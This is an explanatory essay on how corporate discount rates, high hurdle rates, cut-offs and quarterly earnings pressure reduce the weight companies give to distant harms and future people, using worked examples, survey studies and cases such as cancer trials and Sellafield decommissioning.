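# Corporate short-termism, discount rates and the weight companies give to future people

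## What discounting is and how companies can undercount future people

Discounting is the standard way to compare sums of money that fall at different dates. For example, a company may be able to spend money now to prevent a loss decades later. It reduces the later sum by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting, then compares the result, called the present value, with the cost today. The yearly percentage is the discount rate.

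Take a chemical company that is deciding whether to put a stronger lining under a waste pond. The lining costs $1 million. Without it the pond will leak in fifty years and kill one person, and a court will order the company to pay $10 million. The present value of that payment is

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

where X is the future sum, r the discount rate and t the number of years. Let r be 7%. Ten years at 7% multiply a sum by 1.07^10, or about 1.967. Fifty years multiply it by 1.967 five times over, which comes to about 29.5. Dividing $10 million by 29.5 gives roughly $339,000, so the company would be paying $1 million to avoid a loss worth a third of that, and it leaves the pond alone. At a rate of 1% the divisor is only 1.64, the present value is about $6.1 million, and the lining is a bargain. The answer flips at a rate of about 4.7%.

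The law professors Greenfield and Partnoy (2025) use the same sum, fifty-year period and two rates in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*. Their $10 million is close to the value US regulators assume for a "statistical life", which economists infer from how much extra money people want before they accept a small extra risk of death. They also explain why the discount is rational for a company. Invested at 7%, $339,000 grows to $10 million in fifty years, so the company could skip the lining, set that sum aside, pay the whole judgment when it comes and keep the other $661,000. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the person still dies, and nothing in the formula requires the company to set the money aside.

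Real harms are rarely certain. If the chance of a leak is one in ten, the expected payment is $1 million, and its present value is about $34,000. Adjusting for probability and discounting for time are separate steps, though both reduce the figure. A company that raises its discount rate because a distant harm feels uncertain may be counting the same uncertainty twice.

The discount rate usually starts from the cost of capital, the return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. A company that raises half its money from lenders at 4% after tax and half from shareholders who expect 10% has a cost of capital of 7%. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) gives the textbook rule that a company should invest when a project's expected return exceeds the discount rate, and should base that rate on its cost of capital. A company's hurdle rate is the minimum return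 it actually demands before it approves a project. Managers who put the hurdle rate into the formula are using it as their discount rate, and *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) treats the two terms as synonyms.

The hurdle rate can still diverge from the cost of capital. Companies have to estimate their cost of capital because they can't observe it directly. They can also set the hurdle rate where they like, and Gormsen and Huber note that some may hold it constant for long periods to keep their investment rules clear and stable. Companies often set it above the cost of capital, and a few extra percentage points greatly reduce the present value of amounts far in the future. At a hurdle rate of 12%, the $10 million judgment in fifty years has a present value of about $35,000.

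Governments and economists use another rate, the social discount rate, to compare costs and benefits to society as a whole. Greenfield and Partnoy set it at 1% in their example. Philosophers have long disputed whether it may include any pure time preference, which means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later.

### Future people

The person the leak kills might be a sixty-year-old woman who is ten today, or a thirty-year-old man whose parents have not yet met. The term "future people" covers everyone who will be alive when a delayed harm arrives, including people not yet born. Official definitions of "future generations" are narrower. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) reserves the phrase for generations "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", and a set of United Nations principles includes children and youth in present generations.

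Unlike the man who is not yet born, the ten-year-old has parents who vote, buy things and might hold shares, and she may one day be able to sue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, relations with remote future people are different because those people cannot trade or cooperate with the living, and can do nothing in return when present people damage their prospects. Present choices also determine who future people will be, how many there will be, and whether there will be any.

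Some philosophers conclude that people who do not exist cannot hold rights against anyone. According to the encyclopedia, however, future people will hold rights once they live, their interests at that time will determine those rights, and actions taken now can violate them. Under either view, future people appear in a company's accounts only if someone alive today includes them or a current rule requires it.

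### Three ways a distant harm loses weight

High discount rates get most of the attention, but a distant harm can lose its weight in three ways.

- Discounting marks the harm down, as when the company counts a $10 million judgment in fifty years as $339,000.
- A cut-off stops the count before the harm arrives, as when the company's spreadsheet for the pond ends after thirty years.
- Omission keeps the harm out of the calculation altogether, as when no court will ever make the company pay and the death therefore has no line in the spreadsheet.

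The table shows what the company's calculation contains for the same death in each case, first at 7% and then at 1%.

| How the company treats the harm | Value today at 7% | Value today at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it in full, then discounts it | $339,000 | $6.1 million |
| Stops counting after thirty years | $0 | $0 |
| Expects never to pay for it | $0 | $0 |

A lower discount rate adds weight only to the harm in the first row. Adopting the social discount rate would change the company's decision about the lining if the company expects to pay and its count covers at least fifty years. If either condition fails, the company counts the harm as zero at any discount rate.

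A cut-off and a high discount rate are easy to confuse because both make the far future matter less, and a high rate can hide the effect of a cut-off. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a paper on models for planning energy systems, includes a small example that separates them. One option's cost rises steadily over time, while the other's follows the same rise but swings above and below it by a fixed amount. At a discount rate of zero, which option is cheaper keeps changing with the year in which the modeller stops adding up costs, however late that year is. At 3%, discounting shrinks the later swings, and the cheaper option stays the same once the modeller counts about seventeen years or more.

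Ending a company's spreadsheet at thirty years can seem harmless when the discount rate is high, because later years would have added little to the total anyway. At a lower rate, the omitted years would add much more. Someone who wants distant harms to count therefore has to both lower the rate and extend the spreadsheet to cover more years.

Omission has a different source, which Kent Greenfield describes in *The Puzzle of Short-Termism*. He argues that a profit-seeking firm without legal or contractual limits has every incentive to push costs onto people whose interests its financial calculations leave out. Economists use the term externality for a cost that falls on people outside the decision and isn't charged to whoever caused it. Omission can also be partial, as when a company expects to pay for a tenth of the damage it does and so counts only that tenth before discounting.

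### Impatience and disregard for outsiders

People often call all of this short-termism. The word is more useful if it means only choosing a smaller early gain over a later one that is worth more even after proper discounting. Short-termism in this sense is a mistake that harms the company's own shareholders. In *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, the Harvard law professor Roe (2022) tests for it by comparing an action's early profit with its eventual cost to the company itself, properly discounted. If the cost is larger, the company has been short-sighted. If the company and its shareholders come out ahead over the short and long run together, there may well be a social problem, but the company's time horizon is not the cause.

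The pond example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the lining costs $200,000, the company will have to pay the $10 million, and its cost of capital is 7%. Refusing the lining is then short-termism, because it costs shareholders about $139,000 in present value. A 12% hurdle rate would lead the company to refuse, which is an error unless something about the project justifies the extra five percentage points. If the company will never have to pay, refusing even a $10,000 lining is the profitable choice. This is true even for a shareholder who plans to hold the stock for a century and discounts nothing, because the victim bears the loss.

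Roe applies this distinction to familiar complaints about companies. Underinvestment, cuts to research and share buybacks that drain cash could result from short time horizons. Pollution, the mistreatment of employees and financial risks that endanger the whole economy are mostly cases of companies leaving others to bear the harm, which they can do for decades. Roe compares this to drivers, who add to global warming because almost none of the damage falls on them. A longer personal time horizon would barely change that.

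Scandals can make companies seem more short-sighted than they are, because people hear about the ones that got caught. In an example of Roe's, a thousand firms each gain $1 million by harming outsiders, and one of them is later caught and pays $50 million. That firm looks reckless about its future. But each firm's choice was selfish rather than short-sighted, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of the penalty is an expected cost of only $50,000, against a gain of $1 million.

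The original pond example fits neither category. The lining costs $1 million, the company will pay for the death in full, and it discounts at its true cost of capital. It makes no mistake against its shareholders' interests and leaves no damages unpaid, but it still lets the leak happen. A decision-maker using a 1% rate would have prevented it. Greenfield and Partnoy call the gap between the corporate and social valuations an externality in its own right, which remains even after the law makes the company pay.

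Roe would answer that governments should deal with it by taxing or regulating the harmful activity. In Roe's account, the neglect of future generations is also an externality, since they take no part in today's markets. Making companies use the public's rate would give them the wrong rate for their ordinary business. Both positions end in public action, but they differ on how much the discount rate matters by itself. That depends on how often companies have to pay for distant harms. When a company never pays, the gap Greenfield and Partnoy describe is real but has no effect, because the company has no future cost to discount.

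### What "structural devaluation" claims

None of the decisions about the pond required anyone to think that a person in fifty years matters less than a person today. This is called structural devaluation, meaning that future people get less weight because of a company's rules and incentives, whatever the people inside it believe. Greenfield and Partnoy make this point about discount rates, tracing the low corporate valuation of future lives to financial markets and the cost of capital rather than to a lack of altruism.

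The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used "structural" in this sense to describe harms caused by unquestioned norms, by the assumptions behind institutional rules, and by the combined effects of everyone following those rules (Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*). The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) retells her best-known example, in which Sandy, a single mother, may become homeless even though every landlord and agent she meets obeys the law and treats her decently.

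Work on discrimination offers a way to test such a claim. Sangiuliano, in *Discrimination*, an entry in the same philosophical encyclopedia, distinguishes two readings of the statement that someone suffered a disadvantage "because of" a trait. The trait must be one of the decision-maker's motives on the first reading, but only has to explain the outcome on the second. On the second reading, an employer who requires a high school diploma can disadvantage a racial group without thinking about race. The usual check for this reading is the counterfactual question of whether the disadvantage would disappear if the trait changed and everything else stayed the same.

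For future people, the trait is when they live. If the leak happened in year one instead of year fifty, with the same victim, probability and judgment, the present value of the payment would rise from $339,000 to about $9.3 million, and the company would buy the lining.

It would count against the claim if a real company spent less on a leak fifty years away than on one next year only because the distant leak is usually less certain and leaves more time to find a cheaper repair. The company would then be treating the future victim as it would treat a living person who faced the same odds. The test therefore has to hold these differences fixed, and deciding what to hold fixed is also a known difficulty when the test is used in discrimination cases. The claim would also fail if the low weight vanished whenever more conscientious managers took over under the same rules, because the managers'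 attitudes would then explain the low weight.

The hardest case for the claim is a company that also ignores its living neighbours. It would refuse to install the lining even if the leak were due next year, so the date makes no difference, and future people fare badly only because they are outsiders. A defender of the claim can reply that they are outsiders because they are unborn, which keeps them out of markets and courts. That reply has some force for the man whose parents have not met, but much less for the ten-year-old.

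### Why frontier AI companies are the sharpest case

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models. One of them, Anthropic, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic warned in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. These warnings appear in a part of the filing that lists risks to shareholders' investments, so Anthropic described the consequences of inadequate safety measures as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and harm to its business.

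For harms of this size, the X in the formula can be far smaller than the damage. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so if it is worth $1 trillion and causes $10 trillion of harm, its calculation leaves out at least nine-tenths of the harm. Human extinction would leave no courts, claimants or shareholders, so there would be no payment to discount.

A company can undercount future people even when the harm is near. At a 7% discount rate, a catastrophe ten years away keeps about half its weight, so the rate alone would not explain a company's neglect of it. But if the catastrophe caused extinction, most of the lives it prevented would have been lived much later, and the people who would have lived them cannot buy the company's products, hold its shares or take it to court.

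## Hurdle rates and what they do to distant outcomes

The company with the waste pond discounted at 7%, its cost of capital. Large companies typically set their hurdle rates above their cost of capital. The higher rate has little effect on the value of a machine that earns back its price in three years, but it greatly reduces the weight given to a harm fifty years away.

### How a company sets and applies a hurdle rate

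A company's finance staff first estimate its cost of capital. The cost of borrowing is fairly easy to estimate, because the company knows what interest it pays. To estimate the return shareholders require, staff usually take the interest rate on safe government debt and add a premium, which is larger for companies whose shares swing more than the market does. Senior executives then choose the hurdle rate, often by adding a margin to the cost of capital. *CFOs Still Spurning Value-Creating Projects* (2017) quotes a finance chief who adds about two percentage points to growth projects, in case the project or its execution goes wrong.

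Divisions then have to show that their proposals clear the hurdle. Some companies calculate a project's internal rate of return, the discount rate at which its net present value is zero, and compare it with the hurdle. The $1 million pond lining has an internal rate of return of about 4.7%, so even a company with a 5% hurdle would reject it. Other companies discount all of a project's costs and income at the hurdle rate and approve it if the total is positive.

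Gormsen and Huber point out that the two methods usually agree but can diverge when a project has more than one internal rate of return. A large cost at the end of a project's life can produce a second rate. Suppose a mine costs $100 million to open, pays $300 million after three years and leaves a clean-up bill of $1 billion in year fifty. Its net present value is zero at about 3.6% and again at about 44%, and if a manager reports the 44%, the mine will clear almost any hurdle rate. The mine also looks worthwhile at a discount rate of 15%, with a net present value of $96 million, because the clean-up then counts for less than $1 million. At 2%, its net present value is minus $189 million.

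### How high the rates are

In autumn 1990 the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers asked chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies, among the largest in the United States, what hurdle rates they used. Their 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, gives an average of 12.2% after inflation. Shareholders had on average earned distinctly less than that over the previous half-century, and lenders much less. A few very high answers pulled the average up. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, derive a median of 10% from the same data. They also convert the 12.2% average to about 17.8% before inflation, the form in which most companies state their rates.

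In October 2003, Jagannathan's team surveyed 4,600 finance chiefs, of whom only 127 replied. The team left the phrase "cost of capital" out of the questionnaire because people tend to give the answer they think a researcher wants. *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Mante, 2017) reports that respondents' hurdle rates averaged 15.1%, with a median of 15.0%. Most respondents had identified their companies, so the researchers could calculate the cost of capital from market data. It averaged about 8%, according to *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (Ramberg, 2017). Yet about three-quarters of the companies had said the rate they gave was their cost of capital, so some of the gap may come from companies overestimating that cost rather than deliberately adding a margin.

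A survey that fewer than 3% of recipients answer is weak evidence by itself. Gormsen and Huber instead used what managers of listed companies tell investors on quarterly earnings calls. Managers have reasons to be accurate on these calls, since analysts can check the stated rate against later investments and lawyers use the calls as evidence in securities lawsuits. For the main study, research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts, with at least two reading each paragraph, and recorded a rate only when a manager explicitly stated a minimum return. By October 2025, Gormsen and Huber had about 7,000 observations from 3,000 companies in 20 countries, including both discount rates and companies' own estimates of their cost of capital.

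The software company Intuit is a typical example. On a call in early 2014, its managers put the cost of capital at "about 9 or 9.5 percent" and the hurdle rate at 15%. A $1 billion loss fifty years later would have had a present value of about $12 million at the cost of capital and $0.9 million at the hurdle rate.

Across the companies in the main study, the average stated hurdle rate was 15.7%, and the average cost of capital was 8.4%. Much of this seven-point gap comes from how companies account for overhead. Many leave head-office costs out of a project's projected expenses and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Where Gormsen and Huber could be sure that a company had counted all its overhead as an expense, the average rate was 11.5%. The remaining gap of about three points is the better measure of how much extra return companies demand.

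A company can count overhead as a project cost or cover it by adding four points to the discount rate. The two methods may lead to the same decision about opening a shop, but they give very different weights to a distant harm. The project incurs overhead while it runs, but the higher rate also takes an extra four points a year off a later clean-up bill. A $1 billion bill due in fifty years has a present value of $4.3 million at 11.5% and only $0.7 million at 15.7%.

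The gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital has also grown in the United States, from about three points in 2002 to five in 2020, mainly because the cost of capital fell and hurdles did not follow. Most companies change their hurdle less than once in five years, even though around 70% revise their estimate of their cost of capital within two years. The packaging company Ball told investors in 2015 that its hurdle had been 9% for a long time, though its cost of capital was by then below 6%. When a company's cost of capital changes by one point, its hurdle moves by only about a quarter of a point over three to four years. The fall in the cost of capital should have led companies to give distant outcomes more weight, but it mostly did not because hurdles moved so little.

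These rates affect investment. When a company raises its discount rate by one point, its investment rate falls by about 0.8 points the following year. The sample is limited, since only about 1% of calls mention a discount rate and large companies are overrepresented. The return companies actually require may also be higher than the stated hurdle rate. In the 2017 survey of US finance chiefs, only 20.6% said their company pursued every project it expected to beat the hurdle.

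### What the rates do to a distant harm

The table gives the present value of $1 billion of harm that a company is certain it will have to pay for. Of the discount rates in the columns, 2% is close to the rates governments use for long-lived public projects, 8% is near the average corporate cost of capital, and 15% is a common hurdle rate.

| Years until the harm | At 2% | At 8% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
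| 10 | $820 million | $463 million | $247 million |
| 30 | $552 million | $99 million | $15 million |
| 50 | $372 million | $21 million | $0.9 million |
| 100 | $138 million | $455,000 | $850 |

Even in the 2% column, discounting cuts the present value of a harm fifty years away by almost two-thirds. Raising the rate from 8% to 15% roughly halves the present value of a harm ten years away, divides it by 23 for a harm fifty years away, and divides it by more than 500 for a harm a century away. At a 15% hurdle rate, a company that fully expects to pay $1 billion in a hundred years would spend no more than $850 today to avoid it.

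Discounting shrinks distant costs somewhat less if the company accounts for inflation properly. Stated hurdle rates nearly always include inflation, so the future cost has to include it too. A clean-up that would cost $1 billion at today's prices will cost about $2.7 billion in fifty years if prices rise by 2% a year. At 15%, that has a present value of $2.5 million instead of $0.9 million. A company that discounts today's price at 15% understates the present value because only the rate includes inflation.

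### Why adding a margin for risk goes wrong

A third of the managers who explained on earnings calls why their hurdle rate exceeded their cost of capital, or had not fallen with it, mentioned risk. This makes rough sense for income, because a cautious investor values a risky $10 million less than a certain $10 million, and a higher rate lowers the value of the risky sum.

The same adjustment works backwards when applied to a cost. Suppose a company is certain to face a $1 billion bill in thirty years. At 8%, its present value is $99 million. If the bill could instead be either nothing or $2 billion, with equal odds, the expected cost is still $1 billion. A cautious company would pay more to avoid this gamble than to avoid the certain bill, just as people pay more for insurance than their average loss. But if the finance department raises the rate to 15% because of the uncertainty, the present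 value falls to $15 million, and the company will spend less to prevent the uncertain cost than the certain one.

The error also grows with time. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 15% has the same effect on a future harm's present value as assuming a 6% chance each year that the harm goes away for good. For a harm fifty years away, this amounts to assuming about a 4% chance that it happens, even if nobody in the company believes that.

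The remedy is to put the uncertainty into the expected cost and choose a discount rate that suits the cost itself. If the cost doesn't depend on how the economy is doing, the rate under standard finance theory should be close to that on safe government debt. It should be somewhat higher for a cost that tends to be largest in boom years, because shareholders bear it when they can best afford it, and lower for one that strikes during crashes. In the pond example, 7% is the right rate for the company's ordinary, risky business, but a court judgment that is sure to come should be discounted at a lower rate, which makes the lining more attractive even to shareholders.

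Evidence suggests that companies ignore such differences. Summers (1986), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, surveyed 200 major corporations about the tax deductions they receive in the years after buying equipment. Tax law fixes these deductions in advance, so in theory companies should discount them at a riskless rate, but they typically used around 15%. Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, found that diversified companies invest too little in their safe divisions and too much in their risky ones, as one would expect if they applied a single rate to all of them. Neither study looked at harms, but a company that discounts a near-certain tax deduction at 15% will probably discount a near-certain clean-up bill at the same rate.

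### Which defences of high hurdles apply to harms

High hurdle rates can be sensible for ordinary investment, and the best-supported defence of them is that managers' time is scarce. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, found that companies with plenty of capital but too few qualified people pass up profitable projects to stay ready for better ones. Companies with large cash holdings added the biggest margins, which is hard to explain if the problem is a lack of money. Half of the finance chiefs in the 2017 survey also blamed a shortage of management time and expertise for projects they had turned down. Gormsen and Huber, however, found larger gaps at companies that have trouble raising funds. The studies measure financial constraints differently, and each explanation may hold for different companies.

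Preventing a harm also takes up managers' time, so this defence partly applies here too. But that time is spent today, so its cost belongs in the upfront cost. If lining the pond takes $200,000 worth of managers' time, the total cost rises from $1 million to $1.2 million, and the lining's rate of return falls from 4.7% to 4.3%. The added cost is modest and stays the same whether the leak is due in five years or fifty, whereas the penalty from a higher discount rate grows with each year until the leak.

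A related defence of high hurdle rates is that a company can usually postpone an investment but can't undo one, so it makes sense to wait for projects that are clearly good. *Payback Without Apology* argues that when interest rates are uncertain, irreversible projects should face a higher hurdle if they pay back slowly. The case for waiting can also apply to preventing harm. A company with a 15% hurdle that knew the date of the leak would refuse to line the pond today, but would approve the lining about sixteen years before the leak, when the $10 million judgment had a present value of just over $1 million. Nobody would die, and the company would have had the use of its money for more than thirty years.

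Delaying prevention works only if the company knows when the harm will occur and can still prevent it late. If waste has been seeping into the groundwater since the first year, or the company has sold the site by the time it planned to act, the delay can't be undone. A high hurdle rate does the most damage where prevention has to start early.

Over-optimistic forecasts are a weaker justification for high hurdle rates. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, found from surveys of finance chiefs that companies' internal forecasts are miscalibrated and that companies trust them only two years ahead. If managers routinely overestimate future income, a higher hurdle rate offsets the error by lowering the income's present value. But optimists also underestimate future costs, and a higher rate makes those look even smaller. A higher rate does help when a safety department exaggerates a danger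 to win a bigger budget, but the size of the correction depends on how distant the danger is, when it should depend on how much the department exaggerates.

Managers mostly defend their hurdles to investors as a form of discipline. In 59% of the 123 calls where they gave a reason, they said that a high or stable rate helps create value. Fukui, Gormsen and Huber suggest in *Sticky Discount Rates* that a fixed rate may be a "lesser evil", because it stops division heads from building empires and avoids a difficult estimate. In their model, a fixed rate costs a company about 5% of its value. A high hurdle can also protect future people by accident. If the mine's $300 million came in year ten instead of year three, a company with an 8% rate would open it and one with a 15% hurdle would not. If companies simply lowered their hurdles, they would therefore approve more projects that pay off slowly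 and end in harm, as well as more prevention. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the harm companies expect to pay for.

### Cancer trials and very long leases

Stated hurdle rates are only indirect evidence of how companies treat slow projects, and the projects that companies never start are hard to observe. Cancer research helps with this problem because the stage of a cancer roughly determines how long it takes to test a drug. A company usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes more time for early-stage cancer because those patients live for years with or without the drug. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials. A private company funded a 3-year trial for patients whose cancer had spread, while the National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for patients whose cancer had not.

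The same pattern appears across all cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 were for cancers still in one place, and 523 were for prevention. Adjusting for the years of life lost at each stage changes the pattern little.

There might be fewer promising research ideas for early cancers. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept evidence other than survival, so that trials can be short even when patients live long. Among those cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. Shorter trials are also better for society, so a wise public funder would favour them to some extent. Publicly funded trials became rarer as delays grew, but privately funded ones declined significantly faster. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about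 890,000 years of life because of these delays.

This is good evidence that companies neglect slow research, but it doesn't show that discount rates are the reason. A US patent lasts twenty years, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound. If a trial then takes 18 years, the company has two years of protected sales left, which would deter even a company that didn't discount future sales. Budish and colleagues say their results can't separate the effect of patents from that of short-termism. Discounting probably adds to the problem, since at a 15% rate a dollar of sales has a present value of 66 cents after 3 years and 8 cents after 18. Starting the patent term when the drug reaches the market would fix the loss of protected sales but not the effect of discounting.

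Property prices suggest that people outside companies can give the far future much more weight. In the United Kingdom and Singapore a buyer can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or for a fixed term, as a leasehold. The gap in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical 100-year leasehold is what buyers will pay today for everything after year 100. If they discount at a rate r and expect rents to grow at a rate g, that part makes up a share of the freehold's value equal to

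e^(−(r − g) × 100)

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found that 100-year leaseholds sell for over 10% less than freeholds, which by their estimates implies a discount rate below 2.6% for payments a century away. They used records of UK home sales from 2004 to 2013 and Singaporean ones from 1995 to 2013, and adjusted for differences in location and in the buildings. With a discount rate of 6.5% and rent growth of 0.7%, rents after the first 100 years would make up only 0.3% of a freehold's value, too little for most buyers to notice. A harm of $1 billion in a hundred years has a present value of about $77 million at 2.6% and about $850 at a 15% hurdle rate.

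Home buyers can behave this way without caring about the next century. Someone who plans to sell in ten years will pay more for a freehold because the next buyer will too, and that buyer expects the same of the one after, so today's price reflects the distant value. Most distant harms aren't priced this way, because nobody can buy and resell the benefit of a leak that never happens. The study therefore doesn't show that people would pay as much to protect strangers a hundred years from now. But because it shows that a market can put a substantial price on the distant future, it counts against the idea that investors simply demand rates like 15% at every horizon.

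### How a changed rate moves a recorded obligation

The discount rate affects how large an existing obligation looks in the accounts, as well as whether a company acts. The clearest example comes from a public body, the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which cleans up old nuclear sites. The largest is Sellafield, in north-west England. According to the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), the work there will cost £136 billion before discounting, and the authority expects to have demolished all the buildings by 2125.

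In its 2017/18 accounts the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority put the undiscounted cost of cleaning up all its sites at £121 billion. Lowering the discount rate by half a percentage point would have added about £69 billion to the discounted figure it reports as its liability, and raising it by half a point would have removed about £49 billion, with no change to the planned work. Half a point compounds to about 65% over a century, so even a small revision to the rate can change the liability by more than years of revised engineering estimates. Until 2011/12 the authority used a rate of 2.2%, which kept the discounted total below the undiscounted one. A negative rate, which is possible after adjusting for inflation, makes the discounted total higher than the undiscounted one.

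At a 15% hurdle rate, a £1 billion demolition job in 2125 would have a present value of about £1,000. Companies choose their own hurdle rates, but accounting rules constrain the rate they use to value an obligation like this one, and that rate is far lower. A company could therefore report a large clean-up liability in its accounts and still reject, at its hurdle rate, a project that would reduce that liability.

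The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows a milder version of the same problem. It puts the discounted liability at £114.5 billion, up from £112.2 billion a year earlier, mainly because of revised plans. The chief financial officer, Kate Bowyer, explains that the changes were larger before discounting, which shrank them because they lie so far in the future. Bowyer also writes that tight budgets have led the authority to defer some work, which keeps sites open for longer and raises the total cost. At the old 2.2% rate, delaying a job by ten years would reduce the recorded liability unless the delay raised the job's cost by more than 24%.

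## Quarterly earnings targets and executive pay

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority deferred work because its budgets were tight. Managers of listed companies have a further reason to defer costs. Deferring a cost raises this quarter's profit, and investors and boards judge managers partly by that figure. Even a company that sets its hurdle rate at its cost of capital could turn down worthwhile spending because the expense would reduce the current quarter's profit.

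Listed companies in the United States report their profits every three months. Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts beforehand, and the consensus forecast becomes a target for the company.

### How rational investors can still create pressure

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein showed that the pressure can persist even if investors can see through a single quarter's profit.

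In Stein's model, investors see a company's reported profit but not the health of the business behind it. Part of any rise in profit is luck, but part will last, so $1 of unexpected profit can add more than $1 to the company's market value. Managers can borrow from future profit without investors noticing, for instance by skipping maintenance or offering discounts that pull next year's sales into this year. Borrowing a little costs the company little, but each further dollar borrowed costs it more later. Managers care about today's share price as well as the company's eventual value, perhaps because they plan to sell shares or fear a takeover.

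Some invented numbers show how these pieces fit together. Suppose each $1 million of unexpected profit adds $4 million to the company's market value. The manager gives today's market value a weight of one-fifth and the company's eventual value a weight of four-fifths. Borrowing b million dollars from future profit destroys b²/20 million dollars of eventual value, so the next million destroys about b/10 million. The manager keeps borrowing as long as

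0.2 × 4 > 0.8 × b/10

and stops at b = 10. The company reports $10 million of extra profit this year and loses $5 million of its eventual value.

Investors know the manager's incentives, so they expect the $10 million, subtract it and value the company correctly. The manager gains nothing by borrowing but would do worse by stopping. Profit would then come in $10 million below what investors expected. They couldn't tell whether the manager had stopped borrowing or the business had weakened, so they would mark the company down by $40 million, although it would be worth $5 million more. A promise to stop wouldn't help, because if investors believed it, the manager could borrow $10 million anyway and raise the market value by $40 million.

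Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Managers and shareholders would both be better off if managers didn't borrow from future earnings and investors didn't expect them to, but investors punish a manager who stops while they still expect it. This is short-termism in the strict sense, because the company's own shareholders lose $5 million.

In the model, the pressure would weaken if investors could see the borrowing, because it would no longer raise the share price. A manager who gave no weight to today's price wouldn't borrow at all. We can't tell from the model how large the loss is in real companies.

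### What finance chiefs admit to

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. To make profits look smoother over time, 78% would give up some long-term value, though most of them only a small amount. Citing the same survey, Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) reports that around 90% of managers felt pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and that almost half would rather reject a project that adds value than miss the analysts' forecast.

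The executives were answering questions about hypothetical choices, and saying yes had no consequences for them. But they had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money. The survey is good evidence that the temptation is common, though it provides only weak evidence of how much value companies lose to it.

### Companies that just meet their targets

Terry, an economist at the University of Michigan, looked for signs of this behaviour in company accounts. If managers did not steer their results, about as many companies should fall just short of the forecast as land just above it. Among about 2,500 US listed companies from 2003 to 2018, results within 10% of the forecast were about 1.8 times as likely to be above it as below it.

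Research and development (R&D) is convenient to cut. Under US accounting rules, a company subtracts R&D spending from profit immediately but spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is used. R&D spending is also large, at around 60% of profits for a typical company in Terry's data. A manager can trim it quickly by buying fewer supplies, and the lost discoveries might have been years away.

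Terry compared companies that just met their forecasts with companies that just missed them, adjusting most outcomes for lasting differences between companies and for each year's economic conditions.

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in R&D spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
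| Growth in spending on plant and equipment | No clear difference |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Total pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that one of them leaves in the following year | 2.8 points lower, against an average of 12.3% |
| Share returns around the announcement | 4.4 points higher |

The result for plant and equipment supports the idea that managers are influencing profit, because cutting spending on a machine does little to raise this year's figure. The fall in patents suggests that the R&D cuts are real, not just relabelled expenses. The last three rows help explain why managers make these cuts.

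Some companies are in the "just met" group because they cut R&D to get there, so Terry uses the gap to detect that behaviour, not to measure the effect of meeting a target. Multiplying the 4.4 points by the number of companies wouldn't give a national total, because managers who are unsure how the year will end may cut a little everywhere to be safe. That shrinks the gap at the target but, in Terry's model, increases the total damage.

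### How the pressure can help shareholders and harm society

Terry argues that boards tolerate the pressure of earnings targets, even if it leads managers to cut good research, because it also curbs managers' tendency to spend too much on R&D. Research brings managers prestige and a bigger company to run, so without that pressure they will fund projects that don't repay shareholders.

In the simplest version of the model, the manager spends on R&D until

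1 − φ + θf = the present value of profit from the last dollar spent

Here φ is the manager's private enjoyment of each dollar of R&D, θ is the penalty for missing the profit target, and f is the amount by which another dollar of R&D raises the chance of a miss. With no penalty, the manager spends until the last dollar returns only 1 − φ, which is less than it cost. The board can fix this by setting θ so that θf = φ. The expected penalty from another dollar of R&D then offsets the manager's private enjoyment of it, and the manager spends what shareholders would want.

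Terry fitted a fuller version of the model to the company data. In this version, managers behave as if a dollar of R&D cost them about 91 cents, and pressure to meet targets adds back an average of 2.4 cents. Boards leave most of the bias toward R&D in place because the pressure also leads managers close to a target to make cuts that hurt the company. Removing the pressure but not the bias would lower the average company's value by about 1.25%, or $189 million. It would also raise annual economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points and social welfare by 1.1%, equivalent to people consuming 1.1% more every year.

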